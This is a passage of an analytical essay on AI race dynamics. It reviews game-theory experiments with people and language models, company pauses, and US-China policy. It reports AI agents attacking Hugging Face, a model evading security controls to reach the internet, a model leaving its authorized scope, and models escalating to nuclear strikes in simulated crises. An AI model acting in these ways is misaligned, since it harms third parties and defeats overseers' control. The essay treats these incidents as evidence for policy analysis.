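| Maximum risk | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Game | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
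| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

The risk-dominant choice changes from Unsafe at 60% risk to Safe at 90%, so a player with no idea what the rival will do should switch as well, but the participants as a group did not. Strategies that copy the rival's last move complicate the analysis but don't remove the predicted change. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an imitation model that includes such strategies, which predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. The model fits the participants best if payoffs have little influence on whom players copy and players often switch strategies at random, but with those settings it does little to explain the participants' choices.

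Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant in their regressions. The 10% group also played months later than the 60% group, and about 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

### Following a rival and falling behind

After the null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Patterns found this way need to be confirmed in new data, because researchers who look for many patterns will find some by chance.

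The clearest pattern was that participants followed their rivals. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (a regression coefficient of 0.607). For example, a participant who would have chosen Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair to have its own general tendency toward Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

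This finding is relevant to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that a country can cause its rival to race by racing. It also offers some support for models in which rivals keep to a slower pace because each would respond if the other sped up. People behave similarly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where many play something like tit for tat, so the direction of the effect is probably not specific to this game.

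According to the paper's title, falling behind drives unsafe development. Participants who were behind did choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the regressions only partly support the title's claim. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction, and a simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases finds no clear effect of position. Because Unsafe choices produce leads, people who like to choose Unsafe tend to be ahead, which can hide any tendency to take more risks when behind.

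Participants who were behind also had a reason other than fear to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe could hurt them only if they caught up. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier contest experiments in which people also often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took nearly everything. The closest precedent they cite is Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), a laboratory patent race with repeated decisions and technological uncertainty. A patent race tests how people compete to be first, so it is more relevant to the premise that the winner gets a prize than to the premise that everyone shares a catastrophe.

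Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant a rival and a chance to win a large prize. They had no comparison group without a rival or with a much smaller prize, so we can't tell how many people chose Unsafe because of the competition and how many because it paid more in every round.

The risk in the experiment was also private, whereas most arguments about AI concern a shared catastrophe, which a developer could not escape by coming second. This difference changes what a sensible player does. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who also always chooses Unsafe ties for first place and can expect to earn 6.8. A player who chooses Safe once and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 16.6 with no risk.

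The experiment is modest evidence that competing executives and governments would respond to each other's risk-taking, but it provides no evidence about how often they would take risks. The participants played for a few pounds in about 20 minutes and could not talk to each other, hire a safety team or ask for a law. An executive who faced a real chance of killing people might be far more careful, or might take more risks because they had far more to gain from winning.

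### People in the roles of leaders

The role-play game Intelligence Rising comes closer to the decisions the theory is about, because its participants act as the leaders of states and AI companies. The organizers have run the game for several years and describe what they learned about role-play in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

Most of the players came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The organizers found no clear link between a player's confidence and the accuracy of the portrayal. Even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. If players in the Chinese roles decide to race, their choice may mainly reflect what Western participants expect of Chinese leaders.

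Over the years, participants arrived knowing more about AI risk and played their roles with more confidence. The organizers found that this shifted the games toward the harder problems of racing and coordination. But people who have read that AI races end badly may act out what they have read. Role-play can reveal options that a two-by-two matrix leaves out, and it may prepare officials for a crisis. But it is a poor way to estimate how likely real leaders are to race, because the players' own assumptions largely determine what the leaders in the game want.

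### Language models in the same race

Experiments with language models are cheap to repeat, so researchers have begun to use the models in place of human players. Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the same two-player race and compared them with the human participants.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was lower for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%), and higher for three Gemini models (73% to 83%). The models also responded differently as the maximum risk rose. GPT-5-nano hardly changed, while Gemini 3 Flash went from always choosing Unsafe at 10% to choosing it 54% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the theoretical prediction than people's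 choices were.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, was of little use for predicting the model's. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. This uniformity gives a little support to Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that many copies of one AI system might act as a single player, although the large differences between models are evidence against treating all AI systems as one player.

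A language model that makes a legal move may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven they compared with people. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. A newer or larger model might do much better, but the researchers report no equally detailed test of the seven.

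Small changes in wording also affected play. In further tests with Qwen, Pham and colleagues presented the same game through several stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. One story changed the rate of Unsafe play by 34 percentage points compared with an abstract description, but the stories made a difference only when P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe. Qwen had also failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves are weak evidence about strategy.

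Instructions about character had an even larger effect on other models. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. The two are hardly comparable, though, because a person's score measures an attitude they already have, while the description in the prompt is an instruction to the model on how to behave.

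The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so its rate didn't rise with each added player, although theory often predicts that more competitors mean more danger. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

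A simulation with language models therefore can't replace evidence about executives, even when its average result resembles that of people. It is more relevant to a future in which companies let AI agents make competitive decisions. In that case, the choice of model and its instructions could matter as much as the payoffs.

### High-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues tested a wider range of games. They had GPT-5.1 write a scenario for each match they had made between an AI risk and a standard game, then filter out weak scenarios, which left 1,535. In one scenario, the defense ministers of two rival states must each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly. The payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy quickly, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits.

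The researchers had 15 models each play against itself. On average, 61% of a model's choices maximized the two players' total payoff.

| Game | Scenarios | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 98% | 59% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 70% | 31% | 20% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 92% | 91% | 54% |

A player who cared only about its own payoff would never cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but might well cooperate in a stag hunt. Five of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, which the listed payoffs alone can't explain. Perhaps these models responded to the moral content of the stories, since defecting in a prisoner's dilemma looks like exploitation, while defecting in a stag hunt can look like caution.

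The effect of wording supports this explanation. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made the socially best choice less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, by about 11 percentage points on average. When given only the payoffs, without the stories, the models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The models have presumably met many textbook discussions of this game in training, and a bare matrix may prompt the textbook answer. If so, an official who asks a language model for advice on an AI race might get more aggressive advice by including a payoff matrix in the question.

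The researchers also tried to make agreement easier by telling six models that they could exchange messages, sign contracts, pay each other or follow a trusted mediator's private recommendations. The mediator helped most, raising the rate of socially best choices from 62% to about 93%. Contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points overall. In chicken, the rate of mutual disaster rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. A model that predicted the other side would give way often pressed ahead, which is the choice that chicken's payoffs reward in that case.

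These results are relevant to the premise that players cannot rely on an agreement, but only for players who believe the prompt. The mediator was just a paragraph of text, and the models had no history of broken promises to make them doubt it. The scenarios also don't show whether real conflicts over AI are prisoner's dilemmas, because the researchers chose the game first and had a model write a story to fit it. The results probably overstate cooperation because each model played against a copy of itself. When different models played each other, the cooperation rate was 6 points lower on average.

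### Simulated nuclear crises

The games in that benchmark end after one move, so they leave out threats, reputations and gradual escalation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games that lasted 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and at the same time chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

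Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's actions to that level from a slightly lower one. No model ever chose any of the eight available forms of concession, even when it was losing.

Deterrence by sabotage, the strategy of Hendrycks and his co-authors, requires a threatened state to back down. In Payne's games, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after one side took a nuclear action, even just a threat. If governments behaved like this, threats against AI projects would be more likely to start a war than to prevent one.

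There are good reasons to doubt that they would. No people played Payne's game, so it has no human baseline. Payne cites an earlier study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Payne's scenarios also pushed toward conflict. In one, the leader of a rising power was told that the opportunity might not come again, and some leaders had a reputation for taking risks. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in nuclear strikes, whereas both sides might lose everything in a real nuclear war. A model that treats such a crisis as a contest to win may therefore be following its instructions correctly.

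The effect of deadlines may be more useful for predicting how AI systems will behave. In games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 played six sides, used nuclear weapons as one of them, and lost every game against other models. In games with a known final turn, it played eight sides, used nuclear weapons as all of them, and won 75% of its games against other models. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn before the deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

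Payne's games give a reason to test AI systems under deadlines and when they are losing, because a system that shows restraint in an open-ended test may not do so when time is running out. The games don't show that the people running an AI company would likewise drop their precautions near the end of a race.

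## What AI developers have done under competition

AI executives have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, but no experimenter sets their payoffs or holds other conditions constant. Their conduct can be evidence that one game describes their situation better than another only where the two games predict different behavior.

### What each game predicts

With two choices, a developer can respond to its rivals in four ways.

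| Game | If rivals race | If rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races |
| Stag hunt | Races | Holds back |
| Chicken | Holds back | Races |
| Mainly private danger | Holds back | Holds back |

In the last row, a careless developer bears most of the resulting harm itself, for example through lawsuits or stolen models. Holding back is then the dominant strategy, as in the harmony game.

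A developer that races while its rivals race could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. We could tell which by seeing whether it kept racing after all its rivals had stopped, but this has not yet happened among the leading developers. A developer that holds back alone fits neither game, unless it wrongly expected its rivals to follow. Unilateral pauses are therefore the most informative cases, as long as the developer gives up enough to count as holding back.

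### Signs of pressure

In The New Indian Express, the Indian politician Manish Tewari calls the AI race a "textbook prisoner's dilemma" and cites shorter safety testing as an example of the harm. OpenAI gave GPT-4 six months of safety evaluation in 2023, but it gave testers of its later o3 model less than a week. The comparison comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, to which OpenAI responded that automation had made its evaluations faster. If so, the company gave up less safety than the difference in time suggests. Even a reckless cut would fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games developers race when their rivals do. The example is better evidence of a trade-off between safety and speed, since months of testing would have delayed the release.

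Some companies have made their safety policies depend partly on their rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs its safeguards against severe harm, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

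These conditions look like the policy of a player in a stag hunt. A company that feared mainly for itself would have no reason to relax its safeguards because a rival had done so. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rivals were careful, so its promise to be careful when they are would be false. It might still make that promise to reassure customers or regulators, so the text of a policy can't rule out a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's condition also has a simpler rationale. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gains no safety by slowing down if a rival that is level with it keeps racing.

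### Pauses after security failures

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back several times in 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had caused similar, less severe incidents |
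| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had evaded security controls and reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next models, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

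OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) covers OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

In the first four cases, a company held back without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. This contradicts both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, if they are taken literally. But each case followed a security failure or a failed test, and either one gives a company reasons to stop that have little to do with the race.

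Suppose a pause costs a company 5, a serious breach would cost it 50 in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and fixing the problem during the pause would halve the chance of a breach. If managers put that chance at 4%, pausing cuts expected losses by only 1, so they carry on. If an incident raises their estimate to 30%, pausing cuts expected losses by 7.5, so they stop. This calculation leaves out rivals' conduct and any shared catastrophe. After the repair, the company returns to whatever game it was in before.

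OpenAI had several private reasons of this kind. Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to Tewari. Altman said that a greater focus on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because customers were using GPT-6 Astra so heavily (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). A pause in training may cost less when customers can use the idle chips, though there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

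The timing also suggests that the August pause was more about fixing a problem than about ceasing to compete. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and began releasing Astra the following week.

We could learn more from how a pause ends. If the danger is mainly private, a company should resume once it has fixed the problem, whatever its rivals are doing. In a stag hunt, a company should stay paused longer if its rivals pause too. In September, OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. That condition concerns only OpenAI's own systems, so it fits private danger better than a stag hunt.

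### Pledges, a letter and an accord

Promises are weaker evidence than pauses because they require less sacrifice. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed the open letter that AI company employees began in July, according to Fudenberg and Koh. thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. The letter did not commit any company to slow down. The signatures show that many people who work on AI want the option of slowing down, but an employee gives up little by signing, while the employer would lose revenue and perhaps its position by acting on the letter.

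Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further by making a commitment on Anthropic's behalf. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

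Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match it. The first step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anyone down. Both companies left the slowdown itself to an agreement with others. A player in a stag hunt would do this, but so might a player in a prisoner's dilemma who was waiting for a law that bound everyone.

The absence of a joint pause also doesn't prove that AI companies would rather race than slow down together. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Two companies that would both prefer to slow down together might keep racing because their lawyers advised them against an agreement.

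Five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Gan notes that the signatories accept four layers of controls and audits but face no penalties if they fall short. The terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company could sign the accord in any of the four games, because signing doesn't require it to slow down or risk a fine. Nvidia isn't a competitor in the race the models describe, since it earns most of its money by selling chips to the competitors.

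Its audits could still help in a stag hunt by giving each company better reason to trust the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, they could help only if a breach brought penalties or a response from rivals.

### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. More than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, are moving from building models to safety and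 security work, joining dozens who moved earlier.

Anthropic had no assurance that its rivals would wait. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited AI's ability to improve itself for a leap in its Gemini models. The February policy would have let Anthropic cite its lack of a significant lead as a reason not to pause, so in this case the company was more cautious than its written policy suggested.

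A six-week delay is substantial by the industry's standards, since the median leading model on Epoch AI's index kept first place for about seven weeks. But the loss may be less than six weeks, because Anthropic is continuing research on a smaller scale, which will make up some of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

This case is harder to reconcile with a dominant strategy of racing than the earlier pauses are, but Anthropic may also have had self-interested reasons to pause. A stolen model would hurt Anthropic more than anyone else, and the company was under pressure from former allies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares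 began trading. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had also declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

After the delay, the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and finished the day up 16%, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article. If holding back alone did as much damage as the race matrices assume, we might have expected a fall. But we can't tell from the price what investors thought of the delay itself, because on the same day a brokerage recommended the shares for the first time and the company joined a major stock index, and Amodei had also asked Congress for rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors. Customers may see restraint differently. Hornstein reported in September, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that the two companies' pledges had unsettled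 some of them.

### How much restraint a company will accept alone

Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

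This difference is perhaps the most useful evidence in the record. Anthropic is willing to wait alone for less than a quarter of the time it would wait if its rivals had to wait too. The first days may benefit the company overall by giving it time to find faults in its own model, while later days reduce its lead more and mostly benefit others. If so, one company can face a private danger over the first two weeks of caution and a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma over the next two months. Asking which single game developers are playing may therefore be a mistake.

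The delay and the waiting period could also be meant to influence rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful practices spread through competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the matrices, this raises the payoff from holding back alone (S), because caution attracts talented people. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is consistent with his account, but he offers no data, and rivals can copy a promise more easily than a six-week delay.

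He also concedes that a race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the gains in safety justify the race.

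A delay could persuade rivals that a company is sincere, but only if the company gives up enough by delaying. In the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −9. Suppose that a delay makes a rival 10 percentage points more likely to pause, and that the company sees whether the rival pauses before making its own choice. If the rival paused, a company that puts the risk of losing control at 20% would pause too and get 0, instead of the −1.80 it would get if the rival didn't pause. Making that outcome 10 points more likely is worth 0.18 to the company. A company that puts the risk at 5% would race alone if the rival paused and get 0.50 instead of −0.45, so the delay is worth 0.095 to it. Only a delay that gives up between 0.095 and 0.18 would therefore appeal to the first company and not to the second. Nobody knows whether Anthropic loses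 a tenth of the value of winning by waiting six weeks. If it loses much less, an insincere company would also find the delay worthwhile.

### What the companies would do if everyone stopped

Neither company has said clearly how it would act if all its rivals stopped. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he thinks it can be built safely. If everyone paused, only the first reason would no longer apply. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a universal pause, and presumes he would not. If that is right, a complete halt is a deadlock for Amodei, even though he would welcome a slower pace for everyone.

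Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, instead propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They published the proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and common standards would keep careful companies from losing out.

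OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and has begun publishing its own results although they are commercially sensitive. Publishing these results could reduce each company's doubt about what the others are doing, which is the main obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt. However, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in the Chinese UA.News article that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

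Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals suggest different views of the game. Amodei wants regulators who can block dangerous training and releases, because he thinks a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Such enforcement is a remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, or for a stag hunt in which one player can't be trusted. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't specify the government's role or any consequences for companies that break the rules. OpenAI's proposal would be enough only if companies wanted to comply once they could see others complying.

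### Whether companies keep their commitments

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, on matters such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on these commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

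These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about its defenses, which it may have good reasons to keep private. In a stag hunt, though, disclosure is the relevant measure, because precautions that rivals can't see give them no reason to hold back.

Embedded evaluators could inspect such precautions without publishing the details. Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi reports that neither it nor OpenAI has provided the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is one commentator's assessment, not a systematic study. It points to a difficulty with relying on evaluators for assurance, since a company has the most commercial reason to hide the internal progress that its rivals most need to know about.

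## Whether the United States and China are in the assumed race

AI executives who say they can't slow down alone usually blame China as well as each other. Many models of rival states assume that both governments want to build superintelligence first. If China doesn't want to, the race may be mainly within the United States.

### What Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes this assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). His main claim, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), is that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but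 mostly between American companies. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

He still considers it plausible that AI could one day make a leader's advantage permanent, so his disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about whether China is competing for such an advantage.

He also doesn't deny that the two countries compete. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory from economic victory, and compares the economic contest to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. The difference matters because the size of the winner's advantage affects whether rivals can sustain a pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, when the winner takes everything (an advantage of 1) and luck plays little part, two equal states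 can sustain a mutual pause only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the advantage is 0.3, they can sustain a pause however small the harm from losing control. And if neither country is near superintelligence, racing to put AI into factories may risk no shared catastrophe, in which case their game could be a deadlock.

A race to build superintelligence and a competition to lead in AI more generally look alike from outside, because both require chips, data centers and researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects officials who regard superintelligence as a fantasy to take some of the same actions as those who want it, in order to stay ahead in an important technology.

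### Chinese plans and spending

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, reviews the evidence on Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. On general AI, the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths". China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

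A government could leave superintelligence out of its public plans and pursue it in secret. But Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state program to build AGI would need. The lack of such a move is better evidence than the plans, since large data centers are hard to hide.

Chinese companies also spend much less. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But the lower spending may reflect limited means rather than a lack of interest in racing, because Chinese developers have less capital and fewer advanced chips.

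Some evidence suggests that China is in such a race. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues also cite a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and reports that China warned its AI leaders against traveling to the United States, where they might be pressed for secrets or detained. Both are consistent with an economic rivalry as well as a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

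Chinese institutions have also acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, lists the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. This shows that some officials take the possibility seriously, but not what probability China's leaders assign to q or what they would give up to lower it.

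### What American leaders mean by winning

The US government talks about a race much more openly than China's does. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title and opens by saying the country is in a race for global dominance. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

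American officials disagree, though, about what there is to win. According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration worried that China might reach AGI first and gain lasting dominance. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, said the belief that AGI was close was harmful and had been "effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI czar, said winning means the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology.

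Policy on chips has changed in the same direction. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The Trump administration has since let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting American chips, data storage and AI models around the world.

A government that expected superintelligence to decide its rivalry with another country within a few years would be unlikely to sell that country the chips to build it. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. That argument could make sense in a long economic contest, but it makes much less sense in a race that is nearly over. Rendall and colleagues treat the looser chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted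 as if it were in a race. It is therefore unclear whether the US government is racing to superintelligence, whatever it says, if it is judged by the same standard used to conclude that China is not.

If the race is mostly between American companies, American law could slow much of it without China's consent. An advocate of racing can reply that Chinese models trail by only about seven months on Epoch AI's scores, so a long American halt would eventually put a Chinese company ahead, whatever Beijing intended. This is a good objection to a long unilateral halt but a weaker one to a slowdown that delays American companies by a few weeks.

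### A dialogue on "super intelligence"

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Shortly before, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" between negotiators. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

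The name of this Super Intelligence Dialogue is weak evidence of either country's aims, because the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The agreement left most of the details open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other.

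In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

A working channel between the two governments could stop one from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would do less to prevent a race, because neither side would learn from it how far the other's research had advanced. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows for now. He says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

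### How a false belief can start a race

Even if no race exists, talking about one can help to create it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They saw some basis for the narrative at the time, noting that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced its ambition to lead.

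If one government wrongly believes that its rival is racing, its response can make the belief true. The government changes its policy, and the rival sees the change, concludes that it faces a racing opponent, and speeds up. The first government then has real evidence that its rival is racing.

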